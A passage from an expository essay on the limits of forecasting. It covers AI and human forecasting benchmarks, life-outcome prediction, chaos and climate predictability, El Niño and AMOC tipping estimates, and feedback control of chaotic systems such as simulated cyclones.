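| 90 days | 0.151 | 0.172 |
| 180 days | 0.110 | 0.082 |

The superforecasters' advantage does not shrink steadily with lead time, and both sides did better at 180 days than at 30. This does not mean that half a year is easier to predict than a month, because the number of forecasts differed between lead times and the answers to some questions are nearly certain however far ahead they are forecast. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) recommends comparing each forecast with the market price at the same moment, because a raw Brier score mixes the forecaster's skill with the difficulty of the question. ForecastBench will eventually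 test longer lead times, but nobody can score the ten-year forecasts from its first round before 2034.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that greater ability can make long forecasts worse. They gave about 30 language models the case counts from the first 12 weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in the United States before the vaccine, without saying what the numbers were. The models predicted a range of possible case counts for later weeks. Two weeks ahead, the more capable models were generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between ability and accuracy. By eight weeks the advantage had vanished. At 20 weeks the correlation was −0.41, so the more capable models were generally less accurate.

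This happened because the stronger models were better at recognising exponential growth and extrapolated it too far. Suppose weekly cases have doubled each week and reached 1,600. A model that continues the doubling for ten more weeks predicts 1.6 million. A weaker model that misses the pattern and predicts 2,000 will be much closer if the epidemic has ended by then. The same reversal occurred with COVID-19, house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. It did not occur with influenza, or with artificial series that grew in a straight line before a sudden drop.

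Most benchmarks would not detect this failure. On a yes-or-no question such as whether cases will exceed 5,000, a forecast of 1.6 million scores no worse than one of 10,000. When Merrill and colleagues converted the same forecasts into yes-or-no answers, the more capable models no longer looked worse.

The failure looks more like poor judgement than an intrinsic limit. Every measles epidemic ends, and a forecaster who took this into account would have done better. When the researchers named the country and date for the COVID-19 figures, the more capable models were again more accurate. Naming the subject did not help with hyperinflation, although the models could nearly always identify the crisis when asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stop the price rises, but still followed the trend and predicted prices about seven million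 times too high.

### Predicting individual lives

World events attract thousands of forecasters and a constant supply of news, unlike an ordinary person's life. The largest test of how well researchers can predict such a life gave discouraging results. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) described this test, the Fragile Families Challenge, in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It gave 160 teams records of 4,242 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams also received data from when the child was 15 for half of the families, and had to predict six outcomes at that age for the other half, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.

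The best models explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. A model with four variables did almost as well. It used the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They divided the error into two parts. The first comes from what the records leave out. A parent might die when the child is 12, after the last available record, or a neighbour might help with homework when no survey asked about neighbours. The second, learning error, arises because there are too few examples to find the right rule. The teams had about 2,100 families to learn from and six times as many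 variables, so a real pattern could be hard to distinguish from a coincidence.

A superintelligence could reduce the learning error, especially if it had records of millions of families. It could also design better surveys. But however much it thought about a nine-year-old's records, it could not learn from them about an accident that happened three years later.

*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (Savcisens et al., 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish national registers that treats the events of a life somewhat like the words of a text. The model predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and news reports put its accuracy at 78 per cent. However, about half of the people in the test group had died, far more than in the general population. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people will die, and that the model is right 78 per cent of the time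 both for those who die and for those who survive. It would correctly flag 78 of those who die, but also flag 2,178 who survive, so only 3.5 per cent of the people it flagged would die. That might help a health service decide whom to examine, but it would not reliably predict any one person's death.

Chaos in the brain also sets a more fundamental limit on forecasting people's behaviour, if Heninger and Johnson are right that it makes some of that behaviour unpredictable. AI Impacts puts the Lyapunov time of chaotic activity in neurons at typically less than a second, so even an almost perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original in detail.

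The argument has several weak points. Some parts of the brain do not behave chaotically, and AI Impacts accepts that others may have stable averages. Researchers can rarely distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of the whole brain, except in cases such as an epileptic seizure. Much of what people do also depends on habits and circumstances that last far longer than any pattern of neural activity. Someone who has caught the 8.15 train every weekday for ten years will probably catch it tomorrow. Chaos also does not seem necessary to explain the Fragile Families results, since missing information and too few examples could produce the same errors.

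### How much room there is above the best humans

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and use simple software. They think most of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the events, not from human limitations.

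The scores so far are consistent with this prediction, but they would look much the same if AI happened to be near the human level now and were still improving. If professionals and bots still tie after several more years, while AI improves greatly at other intellectual work, Narayanan and Kapoor will have a strong case. There is some evidence that existing forecasts can be improved, though perhaps not by much. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) tested language models on 4,974 questions that already had an outside forecast. The best model alone had 25 per cent more error than that forecast, but combining the two reduced the error by about 3 per cent, which suggests that the models' forecasts contained some information the outside forecasts lacked.

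Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them, and he expects AI to improve substantially on human experts. His best evidence is the superforecasters, volunteers with a newspaper and some training who beat analysts with classified information, which shows that the analysts had plenty of room to improve. AI has now made much of that improvement, which supports Sotala's view about ordinary experts. No tournament has yet shown AI with a substantial lead over the best human teams.

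Sotala also emphasises feedback, and the lack of it may be a bigger obstacle for long forecasts. Weather forecasters become good partly because they learn every day whether they were right. An AI can practise on thousands of questions that resolve within a week, but it has to wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast. It could instead practise on history or in simulated worlds, provided it did not already know the history and the simulations resembled the real world.

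Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that intelligence is less of an advantage over long periods, where even the best strategists have to rely on rules of thumb. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer-term planning. AI Impacts replies that leaders may also be selected for other qualities, such as charisma. It also argues that finding good rules of thumb is difficult, so the benefit of intelligence may decline over longer periods without coming close to zero.

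The measles forecasts seem to support Barak and Edelman, since greater ability improved forecasts at two weeks and worsened them at twenty. But on the artificial series that grew linearly, the more capable models were still better at 210 steps, the longest lead time tested. Skill also clearly helped Tetlock's superforecasters 300 days ahead. If the advantage of intelligence fades in world politics, it probably fades over years, and the AI tournaments have not run long enough to measure that.

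## What can still be forecast when the exact course cannot

An insurance company can't predict which of its customers' houses will burn down next year, but it can predict roughly how many will. Chaotic systems allow forecasts like this too. Take May's island insects again, with a multiplication rate $r$ of 4, which makes the population chaotic. Over many centuries, almost every starting number still leads to the same mixture of good and bad years. If the island has room for $K$ insects, the share of years with fewer than $n$ of them is

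$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\frac{n}{K}}.$$

With room for 1,000 insects, the population falls below 100 in about 20 per cent of years. If the sea floods half the island, leaving room for only 500, the formula gives 30 per cent. Nobody had to count the insects to make this forecast, but it doesn't show which years will be bad.

### Weather and climate

Lorenz made the same distinction for the atmosphere in *Climatic Predictability* (1975). A *prediction of the first kind* starts from the present state and follows events in order, as a weather forecast does. A *prediction of the second kind* estimates how the statistics would differ under different conditions. Lorenz's example was how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would affect the climate.

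Small errors in today's wind measurements limit daily weather forecasts to about two weeks, but they hardly affect a forecast of the average temperature in the 2090s. That temperature depends mostly on how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how easily heat escapes. A climate forecast is more likely to go wrong because of an error in the model, such as in how it calculates the effect of clouds.

A climate forecast is also conditional. As Lorenz pointed out, calculating the effect of doubled carbon dioxide is not the same as predicting that carbon dioxide will double. Climate scientists can therefore calculate the results of several possible levels of emissions without predicting what people will do. A government that wants to know what the 2090s will be like still needs a forecast of people's choices.

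Averages can be forecast further ahead than the exact course, but still only to a limit. Lorenz suggested that yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. He also noticed that if the ocean tends to stay warm or cool for decades, the next decade is easier to predict but the long-run average is harder to find. A ten-year simulation may contain only one warm spell, so a modeller has to simulate centuries.

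### How an ensemble produces honest probabilities

Suppose a town will be either 0 °C or 10 °C next Friday, with equal chances, depending on which side of it a storm passes. A perfect model that starts from a slightly wrong state will pick the wrong side half the time, so its average squared error is 50. Always predicting 5 °C gives a squared error of only 25, although that forecast is never right. *Predictability and Chaos* (2003) warns that judging forecasts as single best guesses can therefore lead people to reject a perfect model.

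*Predictability of Weather and Climate* (Palmer and Hagedorn, 2006) treats probabilities as the goal of forecasting. To estimate them, forecasters run an ensemble of, say, 50 forecasts, each from a different starting state that fits the measurements. If 25 runs give 0 °C and 25 give 10 °C, the estimated chance of each is 50 per cent. The runs spread out as the lead time grows, until they resemble 50 days picked at random from the same season in past years and are no more informative than the long-run average.

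Probabilities are *calibrated* if events that forecasters give a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100, and that an ensemble can separate 50 wetter days, with rain on 35 of them, from 50 drier days, with rain on 5. The table compares three ways of forecasting rain, using the Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Forecast | Chance given on the wetter days | Chance given on the drier days | Brier score |
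|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Overconfident ensemble | 90% | 0% | 0.175 |
| Calibrated ensemble | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |

A forecast that always gives the long-run average is calibrated too, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ensembles are often overconfident because every run uses the same model, so the spread between runs leaves out errors in the model. Forecasters can correct this by checking past forecasts. If it rained on only 70 per cent of the days when 90 per cent of the runs had rain, they can publish 70 per cent the next time 90 per cent of the runs have rain. A weather service gathers enough cases to do this within a few years, but nobody can do it for an event that happens once a century.

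### El Niño and the memory of the ocean

Forecasters can often predict further ahead by using a part of the system that changes slowly. For weather, Lorenz proposed sea surface temperature. The sea warms and cools more slowly than the air and influences the weather above it, so knowing its temperature some months ahead would show which kinds of weather were more likely.

The best example is El Niño, a warming of the equatorial Pacific that happens every few years and shifts rainfall around the world. Warm water gathers below the surface first. According to the US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), most of the equatorial Pacific was still cooler than average at the surface through February 2026, but the water underneath had been warming since mid-December. The surface began to warm steadily in mid-April, and by autumn a very strong El Niño had developed.

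At the start of December, the World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* put the chance of El Niño conditions at nearly 100 per cent for January to March 2027, 90 per cent for February to April and 80 per cent for March to May, all further ahead than any weather forecast reaches.

The strength of an El Niño is harder to predict. WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) took the close agreement between forecasting systems as a sign of high confidence, but systems can also agree because they share faults. On 8 October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) gave an 83 per cent chance that October to December would break the record for any El Niño since 1950. Five weeks later, the Center had lowered this to about 60 per cent, although the El Niño had strengthened.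 The 83 per cent forecast may still have been sound, because about one in six such forecasts should fail, and a single event can't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. The Center also notes that even a very strong El Niño only makes its usual effects on the weather more likely.

Most operational forecasts of El Niño become much less accurate beyond 12 months, according to *Distillation of CNN Ensemble Results for Enhanced Long-Term Prediction* (2025). Some AI models do better. In *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks* (2026), the correlation between forecast and actual sea temperatures stayed above 0.5 for 16 months in one test and 20 months in another. *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025) reports 26 months.

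These horizons look less impressive in terms of error. A forecast with a correlation of 0.5 explains at most 25 per cent of the variation, so its typical error is at most 13 per cent smaller than the error from always predicting the average ($1-\sqrt{1-0.25} \approx 0.13$). The 26-month result also comes from forecasts of past years, 1980 to 2021, and the model did worse after 2000 and around the extreme El Niño of 1997–98.

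*Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations* (2026) is more cautious. It forecasts from current and earlier monthly readings, much as Takens's theorem suggests, and finds appreciable skill up to about six months ahead. More complicated equations did not reliably improve the forecasts. In one test on past El Niños, the typical error three months ahead was 0.5 °C with linear equations and 126 °C with quadratic ones, presumably because a flexible formula can be very inaccurate outside the data it was fitted to. The record contained only 20 El Niños, which is very few for training or testing a complex model.

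AI can also describe a forecast's uncertainty better. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) presents an ensemble of neural networks that gives the probabilities of four sea temperature categories for each of the next 24 months, so users can see how the forecast becomes less certain with time.

### Systems that can only be followed step by step

Even someone who knows a system's laws and starting state exactly may have no quick way to calculate its future. The physicist Stephen Wolfram studied this with *cellular automata*, rows of cells that change colour according to a fixed rule. Under rule 110, for example, each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. The cell becomes white if all three are the same colour or if only the left-hand one is black, and otherwise it becomes black.

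This rule produces such complicated patterns that, with the right starting row, it can carry out any calculation a computer can. Wolfram claims that some systems are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that nobody can find their state after a million steps with much less work than going through every step. He has suggested that scientists find complex systems hard to model because irreducible systems occur in nature. If he is right, a superintelligence could follow such a system on a faster computer, but its intelligence would not let it skip the steps.

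Mathematicians have proved that no single method can answer every question about what rule 110 will eventually do, for the same reason that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. But this does not prove that the atmosphere or an economy is irreducible, or that any particular question about either lacks a shortcut.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld looked for shortcuts by giving up detail. They replaced each block of cells with a single cell and searched for a new rule that described how the blocks changed. Let $x$ be the original row, $F$ the original rule and $P$ the step that turns blocks into single cells. A new rule $G$ works if

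$$P\big(F^{T}(x)\big) = G\big(P(x)\big)$$

for every starting row, where $F^T$ means applying the original rule $T$ times. In other words, running the full system and then discarding detail must give the same result as discarding the detail first and applying the new rule once. This is called *coarse-graining*.

*On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, presents coarse-grained rules, which describe an automaton's large-scale behavior without tracking its small-scale details. They found such rules for automata in every one of Wolfram's classes, including some automata that he considered irreducible. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that Rule 110 became a much simpler and predictable system when coarse-grained.

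Physicists have long used the same approach. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office containing about $10^{25}$ air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the number of molecules in one half of the room typically varies by only about three parts in ten trillion, so anyone can predict that the air will stay evenly spread.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's result proves that a system can be predictable in outline even when it is irreducible in detail. But other irreducible systems may not have a simpler description, and a simpler description may not answer the question of interest. Some coarse-grained rules may themselves be irreducible. Averaging also works much less well when the parts influence one another. The depositors in the earlier bank example all react to the same forecast, so their individual differences do not cancel out.

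Greater intelligence could help a great deal in working out which details to discard. A superintelligence might find quantities that are as useful for ecosystems or economies as pressure and temperature are for gases, if such quantities exist.

### Rare disasters and shifting averages

Statistical forecasts are least reliable for the rarest events. Suppose a river has a 1 per cent chance each year of a disastrous flood. The chance that a 50-year record contains no such flood is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60 per cent. An engineer with only that empty record can be 95 per cent confident that the yearly chance is no higher than about 6 per cent. The record is consistent with a chance of 6 per cent or one in a million, and a more intelligent analysis of it could not determine which was correct.

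Records of smaller events can help estimate how often rare, larger ones occur. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, a region that has had a hundred earthquakes of at least magnitude 5 should have about one of at least magnitude 8 in a period ten times as long. But this assumes that the law holds for earthquakes larger than any in the record, and the local faults may be too short to produce one that large. Models can also generate thousands of years of simulated floods or storms, although any error in the model affects all of them.

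The averages may change as well. Suppose the temperature on a city's hottest day of the year follows a bell curve with an average of 35 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. It then reaches 40 °C in about one year in 160. If the climate warms by 2 °C and nothing else changes, it reaches 40 °C in about one year in 15. That small change in the average makes such heat about eleven times as common, so a planner who relied on the old record would badly underestimate the danger.

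Forecasters can allow for some of these changes. The Climate Prediction Center measures El Niño by how much warmer the central Pacific is than the tropics as a whole, so general warming doesn't make every El Niño look stronger. But to correct for a change, forecasters have to know how the system behaves under the new conditions. Lorenz warned in 1975 that a formula fitted to present data may work poorly outside the range of those data. His example was the relation between temperature and how much sunlight the Earth reflects, which scientists had measured only between ice ages.

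### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

Gradual warming could also push part of the climate past a *tipping point*, beyond which it changes abruptly to a different state and may not easily return. One candidate is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), which carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. If the circulation weakens, it brings less salt north. The water there becomes lighter and sinks less readily, which weakens the circulation further. A collapse would severely affect the climate of the North Atlantic region, especially north-western Europe.

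A system that is losing stability should recover more slowly from disturbances. Suppose that a fraction $a$ of any departure from normal remains after a year, and that random disturbances of variance $\sigma^2$ keep arriving. The variance of the system's fluctuations is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2}.$$

If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance grows about fourfold, and each departure lasts longer. Researchers look for these two changes as early-warning signals.

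Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004, so in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023) used sea surface temperatures in the northern North Atlantic since 1870 as an indirect record of its strength. To remove the effect of global warming, they subtracted twice the change in the world's average sea temperature. They found that both early-warning signals had been outside their normal range since about 1970. They then assumed that the AMOC had been moving steadily towards a tipping point since 1924, fitted a simple equation for such a change, and extended it into the future. Their best estimate for the collapse is 2065, with a 95 per cent range of 2037 to 2109, while a second method gives 2057.

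The estimate that made the news in 2023, under headlines such as beSpacific's *Gulf stream could collapse as early as 2025*, had a range of 2025 to 2095. *Author Correction* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2025) fixed a coding error that had shifted the estimate by eight years.

Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, found much larger problems. They applied the method to artificial data from a system that could not tip at all, and it always gave a date for the collapse. They also repeated the AMOC estimate with other temperature datasets, which fill the gaps in old measurements differently, and with other indirect measures of the circulation. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had tried one such change themselves. The results varied enormously:

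| Version of the estimate | Date of collapse |
|---|---|
| Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's main estimate | 2065 |
| Subtracting global warming once instead of twice | 2123 |
| Same measure, another temperature dataset | in the 3000s |
| That dataset with other measures of the AMOC | up to after 4700 |
| Allowing for the uncertainty in the observations | 2050 to never |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's 95 per cent range is far too narrow because it assumes that their equation and data are right. They acknowledged that the uncertainty would be larger if other mechanisms were at work. Ben-Yami and colleagues consider the evidence that the AMOC has become less stable much stronger than any estimate of when it might collapse, and they do not conclude that it is safe.

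Later work has looked for warning signs based on the physics of the ocean. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, proposed monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. Their analysis suggests that the AMOC is heading towards a tipping point, but gives no date. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, simulated an AMOC collapse and found that the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. Satellites could easily detect such a jump, but so far it has happened only in a simulation.

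Warming makes the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) collapse in some climate models but not in others. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different rates in one model. When it rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate, the AMOC began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC did not collapse even at 5.5 °C. If this is right, the tipping point has no single temperature, and its date depends on how fast people emit carbon dioxide. However, the researchers added a large, constant flow of fresh water because the model tends to make the AMOC too stable, and this put the simulated AMOC closer to collapse.

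*Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no tipping point in a different model. The AMOC weakened steadily from about 17 million cubic metres per second to 6 million at 7 °C of warming, and recovered when the climate cooled. Doubling or tripling the rate of emissions made almost no difference to its strength at a given temperature.

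Even a good model might not predict the date of a collapse. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, shows that when conditions change quickly, early-warning signals may become clear only after the system has passed the point of no return. Near that point, one of two almost identical simulations can collapse while the other recovers, even though both showed the same signals. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) explains how fast chaos, such as the weather, can make it impossible to predict which of two long-term states a slower system will reach. Chaos may therefore limit predictions of the climate as well as the weather, and a forecaster could give only the probability of a collapse.

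Machine learning can detect approaching tipping points in artificial data, but researchers have hardly tested it on real data, according to *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025). A superintelligence could build better ocean models and design instruments to show which existing model is more accurate. But modern records contain no collapse of the AMOC on which it could test a forecast. Lohmann points out that forecasters of earthquakes and market crashes can at least check their methods against past events.

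## Steering a system that cannot be predicted far ahead

Nobody can predict which way a broomstick balanced on a fingertip will be leaning a minute from now, but a child can keep it upright for that minute by watching it and moving a hand. This is *feedback control*, which means steering a system by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. Each correction requires a forecast of only a fraction of a second. If a superintelligence could steer dangerous systems this way, the limits on long forecasts would matter much less.

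### Von Neumann's hope

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped start computer weather forecasting, hoped that people would one day control the weather as well as predict it. Dubé and Després (1999), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, quote a saying attributed to him from around 1950: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." He reasoned that where the atmosphere is unstable, a small push in the right place could change its course. The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in lectures in 1985 that this was a mistake, because a small push to a chaotic motion leads only to another chaotic motion. According to Dubé and Després, most scientists would have agreed with Dyson until 1990.

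Critics of Heninger's pinball argument side with von Neumann. They say that how hard a system is to predict when left alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to control. The hot gas in a fusion reactor is violently unstable, yet fast and fairly simple control systems hold it in place with magnets. A pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot fast enough, without any measurement or forecast. If the flap of a butterfly's wings could start a hurricane, a similarly small disturbance somewhere could presumably stop one.

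Another reply is that an aligned AI could help save lives without controlling the chaos or predicting when the next hurricane will strike. If people asked it for a plan, it would choose one that works whenever the hurricane comes, such as changing taxes and insurance so that fewer people build on exposed coasts.

Some critics add that if unpredictable systems made good planning impossible, people could not plan either. To show that a superintelligence would do little better than people, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and that no plan can avoid the chaotic parts. Nobody has shown this, though it is also unknown how many regularities are left to find. Engineers build fusion reactors to be controlled, so the ability to control one may not extend to storms or ecosystems.

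### How to hold a chaotic system still

The answer to Dyson came from Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*. A chaotic system never repeats itself exactly, but it keeps passing close to cycles that would repeat for ever if it could stay on them. It can't, because these cycles are unstable, much as a ball won't stay on the ridge of a roof. There are infinitely many of them, and the method keeps the system on one:

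1. Record the system for long enough to find some of the cycles, and choose a useful one.
2. Measure how fast the system leaves that cycle, and how the cycle moves when some adjustable setting changes slightly.
3. Wait until the system comes close to the cycle by itself.
4. Change the setting by just enough to bring the system back towards the cycle at its next step.
5. Measure again, and repeat the correction for as long as the cycle is wanted.

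Nobody needs to know the system's equations. As in Takens's theorem, a record of one variable can be enough.

The island insects show how this works. With $r = 4$ and room for 1,000, a population of exactly 750 produces another 750 the next year, since $4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. This balance is unstable, because any small departure from 750 doubles each year. Suppose a warden can change $r$ slightly by putting out food or taking some away. A formula that Dubé and Després give for this equation shows how large the change should be:

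$$\delta r = r\,\frac{2x^*-1}{x^*(1-x^*)}\,(x-x^*) \approx 10.7\,(x-0.75),$$

where $x^* = 0.75$ is the balance point and $x$ is this year's population as a share of 1,000.

If the warden can change $r$ by up to 3 per cent, she can correct a departure of up to ten insects from 750, so she waits for a year when the count is between 740 and 760. That happens in about 1.5 per cent of years, so she waits about 70 years on average. Suppose the count is then 756. Crowding would cut the next generation to 738, so she raises $r$ by 1.6 per cent and gets 750. Without her help, the population would have gone from 738 to 774, 700, 839, 539 and 994, and then crashed to 24.

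Her correction is tiny compared with the crash it prevents. The same sensitivity that ruins a long forecast lets a small push have a large effect. Ott and his colleagues point out that chaos also offers a choice of many different cycles within the same system. By contrast, a small change of setting only slightly shifts a system that has settled into one regular cycle, and it would take a large change to make it do something else. Dubé and Després showed this choice in a simulation of the insect equation with $r = 3.8$. They held it on cycles of one, two, four, five and seven steps in turn, for 2,000 steps each, without ever changing $r$ by more than about a tenth of a per cent.

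Halving the largest change the warden may make at least doubles the average wait before she can begin control, although extra pushes during the wait can guide the system to its cycle sooner. If random disturbances are nearly always small enough for her to correct, the population stays near 750 but occasionally escapes, and she has to wait again after each escape. If large disturbances are common, the method fails.

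Control also has to continue indefinitely. *Controlling a leaky tap* applies the method to a simulated tap that drips at irregular intervals. The dripping became regular after about 150 drops, but the chaos returned as soon as the control was switched off.

Experimenters soon made the method work on real objects, starting with a magnetic ribbon in 1990. By 1999 others had controlled lasers, chemical reactions and fluids heated from below. Dyson was therefore wrong about chaotic systems in general. But these were laboratory systems with an adjustable setting and little outside disturbance. Dubé and Després wrote that early euphoria about controlling the brain had given way to "a healthy skepticism", because living systems are noisy and may not be chaotic in the strict sense.

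### The price in information

A controller has to get information about errors at least as fast as they grow. Suppose an error grows by a factor $a$ at each step and is known only to lie within a range of width $W$. A step later the range is $aW$ wide. A reading that can distinguish $M$ possibilities narrows it to $aW/M$, and the controller can then push the middle of this range back to the target. The range shrinks only if $M$ is greater than $a$. A reading with $M$ possible values carries $\log_2 M$ bits, so the controller needs more than $\log_2 a$ bits per step to shrink the range.

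If several errors grow at once, by factors $a_1$, $a_2$ and so on, their requirements add up. This is the *data-rate theorem*:

$$R > \sum_{a_i > 1} \log_2 a_i,$$

where $R$ is the number of bits per step. Errors that shrink by themselves cost nothing. The theorem applies to linear systems, in which doubling a departure doubles its effect. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that the same formula holds for keeping a nonlinear system at a balance point, using the growth factors there. Keeping a nonlinear system within bounds from any starting state, in the presence of unlimited random noise, is a different and harder problem.

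For an error that grows fivefold at each step, as in Heninger's pinball game, the minimum is $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits per bounce. To predict 100 bounces, a forecaster needs about 232 bits before the ball moves, which means measuring its position to one part in $10^{70}$. A player steering the ball for 100 bounces needs the same total but collects it about 2.3 bits at a time. The bounces magnify differences in position that were too small to measure at the start, and the player measures them once they have grown large enough.

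In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) worked out the minimum number of different messages needed to keep a system stable when its controller receives one message at each step. The minimum is the next whole number above $a$, the factor by which an error grows at each step, so fivefold growth requires six. If the error grows by less than a factor of two, two messages, or one bit, are enough, and the controller only has to know which side of the target the system is on.

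The insects' departures from 750 double each year, so the warden needs three messages, such as "too many", "about right" and "too few". If birds and storms add or remove up to $B$ insects a year, she can keep the population within

$$\frac{B}{1-a/M}$$

of the target. With $B=2$, $a=2$ and $M=3$, that is six insects. A rare storm might blow away far more than two. For such cases, the scheme of Kostina and her colleagues includes a regular check on whether the system has left its expected range. If it has, the controller searches wider and wider ranges until it finds the system again.

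The minimum applies to instruments as well as messages. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* that no controller can keep the system within bounds if the sensors supply less information about the growing errors than the theorem requires. Greater intelligence can't overcome this limit, because reasoning can't replace the missing readings. Meeting the minimum isn't always enough, either. For example, a controller may have narrowed the state down to two small regions that are far apart, and a push that is right for one would be badly wrong for the other.

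### Speed, force and somewhere to push

Two or three bits per step is very little information, less than an ordinary thermometer supplies. Acting fast enough and with enough force is usually harder than getting that information.

Suppose a controller can move the system by at most $u$ at each step. Without a push, a deviation of $d$ would grow to $ad$ in one step, so the controller can stop it from growing only if $u$ is at least $(a-1)d$. If deviations grow fivefold per step and the maximum push is 1 mm, the controller cannot contain a deviation of more than 0.25 mm. If the push comes three steps late, the deviation has grown 125-fold, and so has the push needed to remove it.

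A fast controller can therefore work with little force or intelligence, as critics of the pinball argument emphasise, because it corrects each error while it is still tiny. A slow one needs either great force or a good forecast. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) proposes a controller for systems that move faster than anyone can measure them and respond. It calculates each correction one or more cycles ahead, which gains time but requires a longer forecast. If errors grow fivefold per cycle, each extra cycle makes the correction about five times less accurate.

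The controller also needs a way to influence the system. Even if seismologists could track every metre of an earthquake rupture, they would have no way to stop it. An AI might invent one, but that would be an advance in engineering more than in forecasting.

### Steering simulated weather

The atmosphere seems the ideal place to test von Neumann's hope, because forecasters already measure it constantly and know its laws. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) began with the three Lorenz equations, whose solution circles for a while in one region, or wing, then switches unpredictably to the other. The experiment aimed to keep the solution in one wing.

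One run of the equations stood in for the real weather. The controller received only noisy readings of this run, once every eight time steps. After each reading, it used data assimilation to estimate the state and made three forecasts from slightly different starting points. If any forecast switched wings, the controller compared it with one that did not and used the difference to choose small nudges, which it applied at every step until the next reading.

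Nudges of about 3 per cent of the typical measurement error were enough. Random nudges of the same size did not work, so knowing where to push was essential. The forecasts also had to be long enough to show the danger coming. The method worked well with forecasts of four circuits of a wing, but rarely with forecasts of less than about two and a half.

Four circuits take about 2.7 Lyapunov times, and each trial lasted 8,000 steps, or about 72 Lyapunov times. The controller thus kept the system on target for about 27 times as long as its prediction horizon. Forecasting the whole trial from the start would have required an initial error about $10^{31}$ times smaller than the error allowed at the end.

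The controller often nudged the system when it would have stayed in its wing anyway. These unneeded nudges did no harm when they were small, but large ones could cause the switch they were meant to prevent.

Later experiments used more complicated models. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme events in a larger simplified atmosphere that the controller could only partly observe. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) added random noise and changing outside conditions to a small model of the jet stream and its storms.

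Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) ran a much more realistic test in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone on a grid of 5 km squares covering an area 2,000 km across. Once an hour for three days, a controller assimilated new readings, ran 100 forecasts of the next hour, and chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. A cyclone weakens as its central pressure rises, so the controller aimed for a central pressure of 960 hectopascals instead of about 955.

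The controller found that the best place to act was about 250 km from the centre. Drier air there weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, which released less heat, and the winds dropped substantially. The team repeated the simulation with the controller restricted to smaller and smaller areas, and it failed only in the smallest.

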